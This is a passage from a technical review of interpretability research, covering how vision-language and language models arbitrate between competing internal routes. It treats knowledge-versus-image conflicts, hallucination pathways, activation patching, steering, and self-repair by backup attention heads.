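Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, combined group removal with a real conflict. They showed pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to five vision-language models and asked either the colour of the strawberry in the picture or the usual colour of a strawberry. The models came from three families and had 3 to 10 billion parameters.

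The models answered the question about the picture well, but their accuracy on the question about the usual colour fell from over 90% with normal pictures to between 18% and 56% with recoloured ones, mostly because they gave the colour in the picture instead. For each model, the researchers kept only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467.

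The researchers then looked for heads that affect the choice between the two answers. For each picture, they swapped a head's output at the last token between the runs for the two questions. In each model, 8 to 24 heads stood out because the swap pushed the answer towards the one from the other run. Setting all of these "promoting" heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on knowledge but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers based on the image.

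Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model answers from the image by default, and that a small set of heads overrides this with stored knowledge. Without those heads, the model goes back to answering from the image. Some of the heads, in late layers, write a colour directly into the output, but most seem to redirect information. In the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, they shift attention between the image and the text.

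The result supports part of this reading. The model still gives the image-based answer without these heads, so that answer has a route that doesn't need them. But the heads might carry information about the word "usually" instead of the remembered colour. The researchers found the heads by changing the question, and a model that lost the information about "usually" would also report the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose testing each question with each version of the picture, to isolate what the heads do only when there is a conflict.

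The asymmetry is also only a single dissociation. Knowledge-based answers were fragile in this task before any ablation, and if their margin over the alternative is smaller, the same ablation will change more of them. The interventions applied only to the last token, so they would miss anything the image contributes through earlier positions.

As a check, the researchers repeated the search, but kept the question fixed and switched the picture between its normal and altered colours. This should favour heads that read colour from the image. The table shows the share of answers that changed when each set of promoting heads was removed.

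| Model | Heads found by changing the question: knowledge-based answers | Same heads: image-based answers | Heads found by changing the picture: knowledge-based answers | Same heads: image-based answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
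| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Image-based answers now changed in 1.8% to 40.6% of cases. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even the highest of these figures is below 68%, and conclude that image-based answers are more robust under both searches. That is true, but the results vary by model. In both Qwen-VL models and in LLaVA-NeXT, the new heads mattered more for image-based answers than for knowledge-based ones. Together with the original result, this is a double dissociation, and a strong one in Qwen-VL 3B. That model seems to have heads specific to image-based answers, which the phrase "by default" tends to hide. In the PaliGemma models, even the heads found by changing the picture mattered more for knowledge-based answers.

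The study also shows why removing heads one at a time can mislead. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 promoting heads were removed stayed the same whichever single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, removing just one head changed 58.7% of knowledge-based answers. Single removals that didn't change the answer still reduced its lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, as one would expect if each head adds part of that lead.

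The asymmetry also appears outside colour. The researchers repeated the procedure on pictures of other strange scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same heads. Removing the promoting heads changed 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of image-based ones. The samples were small (17 to 33 pictures per model), and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

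### Hallucinated objects

A vision-language model hallucinates an object when it reports something that isn't in the picture. Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied this in five models in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by asking about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones shown. For these questions, the image supports "no" while the model's learned associations support "yes".

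The researchers added enough noise to the image's tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or MLP block at a time to its noise-free state and measured how far this moved the logit difference towards the correct answer. Blocks that helped more on correctly answered questions formed the "grounding pathway", and blocks with larger effects on hallucinated answers formed the "hallucination pathway". Both pathways are statistical groupings, because the researchers didn't trace connections between the blocks.

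#### Redundancy within a pathway

To see how the blocks in a pathway combine, Liu and colleagues restored all of them at once and divided the size of the joint effect by the summed sizes of the individual effects:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\text{IE}(\text{all blocks together})|}{\sum_i |\text{IE}(\text{block } i)|},$$

where IE, the indirect effect, is the change in the logit difference. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, with several blocks carrying the same information.

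Other arrangements also give a low ratio. If one block feeds another, restoring either may recover the full effect. Restoring both then recovers no more, so the ratio is 0.5 even though neither block is a spare copy. Effects of opposite sign also lower the ratio, because they cancel in the joint effect but not in the sum of sizes. In LLaVA's grounding pathway, 68% of the individual effects were positive on correctly answered questions. If all the effects were equally large, had that mix on every question and simply added, the ratio would be 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, close to the measured 0.38. For Qwen3-VL the same calculation gives 0.66, well above the measured 0.37, so cancellation does not fully explain the low ratio there.

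#### A change of sign

Restoring grounding blocks shifted the output toward the correct answer on questions that the models had answered correctly, with average effects of +0.13 to +1.59 logits. When the models had hallucinated, restoring the same blocks shifted the output toward the wrong answer, with average effects of −1.08 to −0.07 logits. The effects of the hallucination pathway did not change sign consistently. Liu and colleagues suggest that the grounding blocks still carry redundant information during hallucination, but that this information supports the hallucinated answer.

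The method explains part of this change of sign. Restoring a block brings back its state from the noise-free run, which ended in the wrong answer on these questions. The researchers had also selected the grounding blocks because they had more positive effects on correctly answered questions. The change of sign therefore doesn't establish that the blocks switch roles, but it does count against the simple picture in which a separate source of error overrides a sound visual pathway.

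#### Is this a double dissociation?

Liu and colleagues next reduced the output of the hallucination pathway to a quarter or a half of its normal strength. Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and overall accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. In LLaVA, this worked only when they weakened just the ten strongest blocks, since weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. Weakening randomly chosen blocks didn't reduce hallucinations. When the researchers set the grounding pathway to zero, accuracy dropped to chance in every model. They call these results together a double dissociation.

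The comparison is uneven because one pathway kept part of its output and the other kept none. Reducing the grounding pathway to half strength changed accuracy by 2 points or less. Setting it to zero destroyed accuracy, but it also eliminated hallucinations in four of the five models, because those models answered "no" to everything.

A shift towards "no" may also explain much of the benefit from weakening the hallucination pathway. In Llama-3.2-Vision, false reports of absent objects fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, but accuracy only changed from 84.8% to 84.6%, so other errors must have increased. If half the questions concern objects that are present, as in the set used to choose the settings, these figures imply that the model missed 12% of those objects before the intervention and about 26% afterwards. The pathway may push the model towards "yes" whether or not the object is there.

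### Features that may carry neither answer

Removing a component can also change the outcome of a conflict if the component only helps manage it. The Stroop experiment in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* may be an example. Each image contained two colour words, and the models had to name the ink colours in order. Twelve of the 13 models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word had also conflicted with its ink. People show the same improvement, which psychologists attribute to cognitive control. The exception was a model that already answered every item correctly.

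The study then decomposed the internal activity of one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, into features that can be switched off individually. The features for the written word "red" and for the colour red overlapped in both early and late layers, so reading and colour naming share part of their processing. Another group of features, in layers 24 and 25, was more active when one conflict followed another. Most colour and word features respond to text about their colour, but these were active in many contexts and had no clear meaning.

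Removing this group of features hardly affected agreeing items but sharply raised errors on conflicting ones, to 59.2% after an item without a conflict and 20.8% after an item with one. If the features carried the written word, removing them should have reduced these errors, because the word is the wrong answer. The features aren't linked to particular colours, which suggests that they don't carry the ink colour either. They may instead help the model favour the ink over the word. They can't explain all of the improvement after a conflict, because even without them, errors were much lower after an item with a conflict than after one without.

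Correct answers on the agreeing items are weak evidence that the colour route still works. When the word "red" appears in red ink, a model that has lost all access to the ink colour can still answer correctly by reading the word. A damaged colour route would therefore produce the same pattern of errors as a damaged conflict manager. Plain coloured patches would distinguish the two explanations, because naming their colour requires the colour route but involves no conflict.

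## Swapping or steering internal states to set routes against each other

One false sentence in a prompt is enough to set what a model memorized against what the prompt says. Other routes give the same answer on every ordinary prompt. For example, if the fourth clause of a text states that Tim loves tea, a model that searches for Tim and a model that looks in the fourth clause will find the same drink, and no rewording can separate the two. Activation patching can separate them because it copies an internal state from one run into another, where the state may no longer be consistent with the rest of the run.

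### One swap, four possible answers

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used this method to study how language models find one item of a pair when given the other. Earlier work had suggested that models identify the position of the clause the question is about and fetch the answer from there. The researchers proposed two further mechanisms. The *lexical* mechanism uses the name in the question to find the word paired with it, and the *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

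The test needs two prompts, each a list of who loves what:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt and inserted it into the model's run on the original prompt. They chose the last layer at which this state contains the information for finding the answer but not yet the answer itself. In the second prompt, "clause 2", "Ann" and a pointer to "pie" all lead to "pie". In the original prompt, "clause 2" leads to "jam", "Ann" leads to "ale", and the pointer leads to "pie". If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea". Each mechanism would therefore produce a different answer,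 although neither prompt contains a conflict.

Some questions require something like the reflexive mechanism because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow it back.

### How the three mechanisms combine

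Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two of the tasks and two of the models on all ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. In the middle, the lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer came first.

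The 20% understates the influence of position because it counts only exact matches. Many answers that matched none of the three predictions came from groups close to the one indicated by position. The positional signal seems blurred in the middle of the list rather than absent. It also gets worse as the list grows, which explains why earlier studies with two or three groups found that position was enough. When the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the longest, the results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

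The mechanisms also affect one another, so they are not independent by the strict definition. When the lexical and positional signals pointed to nearby groups, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank, but neither affected the other when the groups were far apart. The reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one when the two were close together.

To see how far a simple sum could go, the researchers built a model of the model. It gives group $i$ the score

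$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\},$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$, so that position can be sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. Each of the other terms adds to a single group, by an amount that depends on where that group is.

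The table compares versions of this equation with the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B on one task. The measure is Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

| Version | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position as a single spike instead of a curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
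| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a spike (the earlier view) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's claim of 95% agreement comes from the full version's average score of 0.95. This score measures how well the equation predicts averages over 150 swaps for each combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, not the share of individual answers it predicts correctly. The bottom row shows that a prediction made without any knowledge of the mechanisms scores about 0.5, slightly higher than the earlier view.

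The equation fits closely even though it has no term that lets one mechanism change the strength of another. The boosting and suppression can therefore explain only a small part of the average behaviour, and the mechanisms' effects are close to additive. The deletions in the table remove terms from the equation, not components from Gemma. They show which terms the equation needs to describe the patched runs, which is weaker evidence than ablating the network would provide.

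### A pointer or the answer itself?

The original design was flawed because "pie" is both what the reflexive pointer leads to and the answer to the second prompt. If the inserted state already contained that answer, the patched model would say "pie" without following any pointer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which isn't mentioned in the original prompt. An inserted answer would make the model output "cod", while an inserted pointer would have nothing to point to. After the swap at the chosen layer, the model did not output "cod". It did when the same swap was made one layer later, after retrieval, so the earlier result can't be because the model was unable to output a word missing from its prompt.

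Blocking attention gave the same result. With the original pair of prompts, the patched model stopped answering "pie" when the last token could no longer attend to that word. One layer later, the block made no difference.

### From the swap back to ordinary prompts

On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms point to the same group, so the shares measured after a swap show which mechanism dominates in a conflict, not how much each one normally contributes. The researchers partly tested agreement with prompts in which position and one other mechanism led to the same item, and the model consistently gave that item. When they removed the name or word that the lexical or reflexive signal needed, the model relied on position, and its errors were spread over the neighbouring groups. Position alone can therefore produce an answer, but not a reliable one in a long list.

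A more serious worry is that the inserted state is artificial. No ordinary run on the original prompt combines "clause 2" with "Ann", and the model might handle this combination in a way it never otherwise would. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) reduces this worry by providing some evidence that the measured shares predict ordinary performance.

They ran the same swap on 22 models and 29 tasks. Thirteen of the models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer, a standard way of giving attention information about word order, and in all thirteen the positional mechanism had the largest share of the three. The other nine models treat position differently in different layers, and in all nine the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Leaving out answers that none of the mechanisms predicted, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in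 Gemma 4 2B.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had trained identically except for their attention layers. Restricting some layers to nearby text didn't reduce the ratio of positional to other answers, but removing RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text as well cut the ratio by about half, from 0.30 to 0.14.

If the model without RoPE in those layers searches more by content, it should do well at collecting everything relevant from a long text and badly at telling similar labels apart. It did score higher than the standard model (80.8% to 35.0%) on a task that asks for all the values stored under one label, and lower (57.4% to 84.6%) when the task was to find one label among four that shared half their words. Neither task involves patching. The change in architecture may also have affected these scores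 in other ways, but the swap was at least useful for predicting them.

### A condition that disagrees with an answer

A swap can also show what information a particular layer carries. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. The model has to test the condition and then choose the word. In most prompts the test result and the word vary together, since a true condition always means "dog".

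The researchers broke the link by also using the opposite rule, in which a true condition means "cat". They started from a run with the standard rule and a number above 5, which gives "dog". Into this run they inserted the last token's state from one of three other prompts, one layer at a time:

| Source of the inserted state | Condition there | Answer there | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if the layer carries the answer |
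|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number not above 5 | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Opposite rule, number above 5 | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Opposite rule, number not above 5 | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The obvious experiment, in the first row, can't distinguish the two possibilities. The experiments in the other two rows can, because there the condition and the answer support different words in the run that receives them.

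In Gemma 3 4B, states from layers 20 to 22 carried the condition. A state from the second row almost never changed the answer, and one from the third row changed it at least 97% of the time. From layer 23 the pattern reversed. The researchers repeated the test with two other models and in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met a criterion they had fixed in advance. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer their rule selected but met it at another. The change is more gradual in Qwen3-8B, where the condition is clearest at layer 23 and the answer becomes dominant only around layer 30.

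Testing a condition and choosing a word are successive steps, so this experiment isn't evidence of parallel routes. But the same design could show whether a layer encodes a preference for memory over the prompt or already encodes the word "Warsaw".

Thavarasa and Sukumar also searched for an internal direction that performs the second step, turning a condition into a word. The direction they found exchanged "dog" and "cat" on every test item but exchanged "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases, so it did not perform the step in general. In Gemma 3 4B it also worked for "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts, so it was specific to the two words and not to the language of the rule.

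### When multiple choice changes the route

The wording of a question can change which route a model uses, even if every answer stays correct. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) examines two routes by which visual information reaches the last token, where the model produces its answer. On the direct route, the information moves straight from the image tokens to the last token. On the text-mediated route, it passes through the question tokens first.

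To set the two routes against each other, the researchers asked the same question about two pictures, such as one of a circle and one of a square. In the circle run, they replaced the states of the question's tokens at every layer with those from the square run. The image tokens still represented a circle, while the question's tokens held whatever information they had received from the square.

The results for Qwen3-VL-4B depended on the task. When naming a shape, the model always followed the image tokens. When asked where one shape was relative to another, it followed the question's tokens in 98% of cases. When asked where a single object was, it followed the image tokens on simple drawings and the question's tokens on 90% of photographs.

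These questions were all open and asked only for a single-word answer, so Salazar and colleagues also tried listing the permitted answers instead. In the shape-naming task, replacing the question's tokens at any single layer had no effect when the question was open. With the list, replacing them in the middle layers often changed the answer, so part of the information was now passing through the text-mediated route. Accuracy was 100% with both formats, so checking only the answers would not have revealed this change. Paraphrasing the question had no such effect, and in the other two tasks the list did not change which route dominated.

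Results from conflict prompts may not hold for ordinary prompts. A conflict prompt adds a false statement or a competing document, which changes the task at least as much as adding a list of answer options does. The added text could move the information onto a route that the model would not otherwise use, and the researcher would then measure that route and mistake it for normal behaviour. Many conflict tests are also multiple-choice, which changes the format as well as the content.

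Worked examples in the prompt may have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), removing an object from one box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, in a way that depended on the boxes' positions. With two worked examples, this positional effect largely disappeared.

An advantage of patching is that both prompts can be ordinary. Salazar and colleagues didn't have to mention a square in the question about the circle. Researchers who use conflict prompts can gain this advantage by patching the same components on prompts without the conflict and checking that the same route carries the answer.

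A route that loses every conflict may still be able to answer. The researchers replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question's tokens from a run with the real picture. The model then correctly named every shape and 82% of the objects in photographs, although the same tokens had almost no influence when they competed with a usable image. Blocking the last token's attention to the image also didn't reduce accuracy on shapes. The conflict between runs shows which route the model was using, while the noise and blocking tests show which one it could use instead.

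### Steering between two documents

Steering adds a chosen direction to an internal state, without copying anything from another run. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) used steering on prompts in which two documents give incompatible answers to a question. In one example, the first document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985.

They collected internal states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, while it answered. Let $\mu_2$ be the average state when the answer came from the second document and $\mu_1$ the average when it came from the first. The direction is

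$$\hat v = \frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2-\mu_1\rVert}.$$

At layer 13, a state's position along this direction almost perfectly separated the two kinds of answer on new questions, including when the documents appeared in the reverse order. That alone is weak evidence of a choice, because the states came from the tokens where the model was giving its answer and could reflect only the word it was about to write.

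Steering is a better test. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5% of 200 runs. Adding the steering direction raised this to 74.7% of the runs with a clear answer, and subtracting it lowered the figure to 32.2%. A random direction of the same size left the figure between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random direction.

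The model may have registered the disagreement even when its answer was one-sided. It mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers, even when the prompt asked it to mention any. Assefa and Cho then steered along other directions, found in later layers, in 109 of the cases where the model had not mentioned the conflict, and it did so in up to 46 of them. Which document the model follows and whether it mentions the other one therefore seem to depend on partly different internal states.

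The researchers also traced the layer-13 signal to about 156 neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14. These neurons contributed more when the documents contradicted each other than when both gave the same answer or only one document was present. As with the conflict-sensitive features in the Stroop study, some of what a conflict prompt reveals may be much less active without a conflict.

### A choice before or after the answers

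Where a network makes a choice affects what steering that choice can show. Minder and colleagues found a direction in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B that controls whether the model answers from memory or from context. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the choice, but the context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. Both answers depended on layer 24, and the researchers suggest that this layer loads one or the other according to the earlier choice. If so, the direction works like a gate, and the losing answer may never reach the output stage.

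In *Hidden Commitment*, the neurons' signal seems to appear after a preference between the answers. Assefa and Cho applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer favoured. Across 30 questions, a preference between the first words of the two answers appeared at a median layer of 4.5, and the neurons' signal at layer 11. They conclude that the neurons reflect an existing preference. This doesn't show that both answers were complete by layer 13, because a direction that only strengthened the second document's answer while the model was still computing it would also change the result.

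If a model does choose only after both routes have produced their answers, that would establish joint activity, since both routes would be contributing on the same prompt. The choice also wouldn't prevent either route from producing its answer, so a researcher could reverse the choice without restarting the route whose answer was rejected.

Reversing the choice by steering would not establish that the routes are independent, because they could affect each other before the choice. In the earlier example, recall gives Warsaw a strength of 3 and copying gives London a strength of 2 when each works alone. On the conflict prompt, the two answers might reach the choice with those same strengths, or recall might weaken copying so that they arrive with strengths of 3 and 0.5. If the model chooses the stronger answer, it says "Warsaw" in both cases, and if steering reverses the choice, it says "London"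 in both.

A late choice also would not show that the routes use different components. One attention head can retrieve both answers, as in the two-layer transformer that Li and colleagues analysed, and the model can choose between them later. This is especially relevant when the answers come from two documents in the prompt, because the model could use the same copying heads to read both.

To test independence, a researcher would have to measure each answer's strength just before the choice, with and without the competing route. Assefa and Cho tracked only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so they couldn't tell which of the two changed.

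## Compensation after a component is removed

When removing recall makes a model switch from "Warsaw" to "London", copying may or may not have been active beforehand. Most of the evidence on this question comes from prompts without a conflict, where removing an important component often changes the output less than expected because later components make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

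### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-documented case was in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task, where the correct answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described three attention heads, called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the output. They also found backup name movers, which take over the copying when the first three are removed.

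*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this compensation. The logit of "Mary" is 2.57 higher than that of "John" in the intact model, and still 2.29 higher without the three name movers. Removing the name movers together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, when it answered factual questions. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly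 disables parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

The same experiment showed a second kind of compensation. Several later MLP blocks had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less, without taking over any of the missing layer's function.

### Calculating self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from selected questions to ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit (the total effect) with the change in the head's own contribution to it (the direct effect, DE):

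$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablation reduces this contribution to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}=-0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, and later parts of the model have offset 60% of the loss.

Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all this.

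One contributor was the normalization step before the logits, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, and nothing else reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

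If a token has a logit of 15, a head adds 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 and self-repair is 0.29. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss, with no change in any other component. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. On a conflict prompt, normalization can hide part of the fall in $D$, but it can't switch the answer from "Warsaw" to "London" by itself, because it multiplies the difference between their logits by a positive number.

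They traced another part of the compensation to small sets of MLP neurons that differ from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally erase some of what a head has written, and they erase less when the head is removed.

A self-repair figure therefore doesn't show whether a later component was active before the ablation. One logit of self-repair could come from a component that was dormant and went from 0 to +1, one that was already helping and went from +0.5 to +1.5, or one that was suppressing the answer and went from −1 to 0.

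### Removing the main heads first

A search that tests heads one at a time in the intact model will tend to miss backups, since a fully dormant head looks the same as an irrelevant one. The method that Gong and colleagues developed, conditional co-ablation, begins with a known set of primary heads and looks for heads that become more important without it:

1. Remove each remaining head by itself from the intact model and record how far the logits move.
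2. Remove the primary heads and record the new logits.
3. With the primary heads still missing, remove each remaining head in turn and record how far the logits move from their new values.
4. Subtract the size of the first movement from the size of the second, and rank the heads by the result.

If $S$ is the primary set, $u$ a candidate head and $z$ the logits after removing the heads in the subscript, the score is

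$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is an average squared change that gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability and ignores any shift common to all tokens. Subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the primary heads are present, and those heads aren't backups.

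The researchers tested the method on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 for guessing).

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the other intact-model methods | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
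| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The improvement depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. When these served as the primary set, the AUC averaged only 0.40. Normalization doesn't explain the improvement, because holding it fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

Even at 0.941, the average backup still ranks below about eight of the 133 heads that aren't known backups. The labels also favour this method somewhat, because earlier researchers identified the backups by what they did after the name movers were removed. In 12 tests covering other groups of heads and prompts, the score's rank correlation with a separate measure of repair was usually positive but averaged only 0.12.

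To check whether the backups are responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the lead of "Mary" by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random figure varied a lot.

In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup heads together added 0.57 logits to the lead of "Mary" before the removal and 1.68 afterwards, nearly three times as much. They call the backups dormant, but the group was already contributing before the removal. Some individual heads may still have been dormant.

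The ranking also underrates suppressors that weaken after the removal. Their effects shrink, so they get low scores even if they account for much of the self-repair.

### Holding later components in place

Conditional co-ablation finds backup heads by letting them act. The opposite approach stops them from acting, to show how much the primary heads were contributing. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show why this is necessary. When they patched groups of GPT-2 heads in the usual way, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, which made the backups look five times as important as the heads they back up.

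Their remedy is the holding test from the rock-throwing example. Let $a$ be the original prompt and $a'$ an alternative, such as one with a different name. The researchers patch a set of components $M$ with their values from $a'$, and pin a set of later components $W$ to their values from $a$. If $Y$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the effect of $M$ is

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).$$

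The pinned components are called witnesses, a term from Halpern's theory of causation. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many random choices of $M$ and $W$. As expected, the primary name movers scored higher on this average (1.16) than the backups (0.60).

The backup heads' scores are also evidence that these heads are active in the intact model, since patching them changes the output while the primary heads are still working. The size of that effect is less certain, because patching can also add support for the wrong name.

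Pinning more components can make the results worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a circuit-search method on these effects and compared settings that pinned none, half or all of the eligible later heads. Pinning all of them made the circuits worse on all three of the study's measures in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task, but removing a circuit did less damage and the circuit alone recovered less of the model's performance. A likely reason is that pinning blocks useful influence along with compensation. A head that works by changing where a later head attends will seem useless if the later head is pinned, and pinning everything downstream would leave only the direct effect.

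With one setting per model, the full search method averaged 0.65 on a measure of how much damage removing a circuit does, only slightly better than the 0.64 for patching one head at a time. Pinning is more useful for interpreting a known primary and backup than for finding circuits in general.

### Was the repair there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components respond in proportion to the strength of an earlier signal, even in the intact model. In their account, weakening the signal changes the components' output along the same line, so nothing switches on after an ablation. They call a component a counterweight if its contribution to the correct answer rises as the signal weakens, and a relay if its contribution falls.

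To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement in question. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact run. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite one.

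Ordinary ablations also correspond to a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda=-1$, which inserts the signal for "false" rather than removing the signal.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution $E_r$ of every later component $r$ on their list by swapping its value for the one it has on the partner statement in the similarly altered model. They then fitted

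$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A backup that switches on only once the signal is weak enough would give a flat line followed by a jump, while a component that always responds to the signal would give a slope throughout. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

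The weights provide separate evidence, since researchers can compare them without running the model. The more closely a component's input weights matched the main neuron's output, the steeper its slope tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.73).

These results are evidence against sudden switching, but not against every kind of backup. The doses used for checking lay between those used for fitting, and a curve predicted the results there better than the line did. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't favour a line over other smooth shapes. They studied only one task and selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth.

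#### One name for three behaviours

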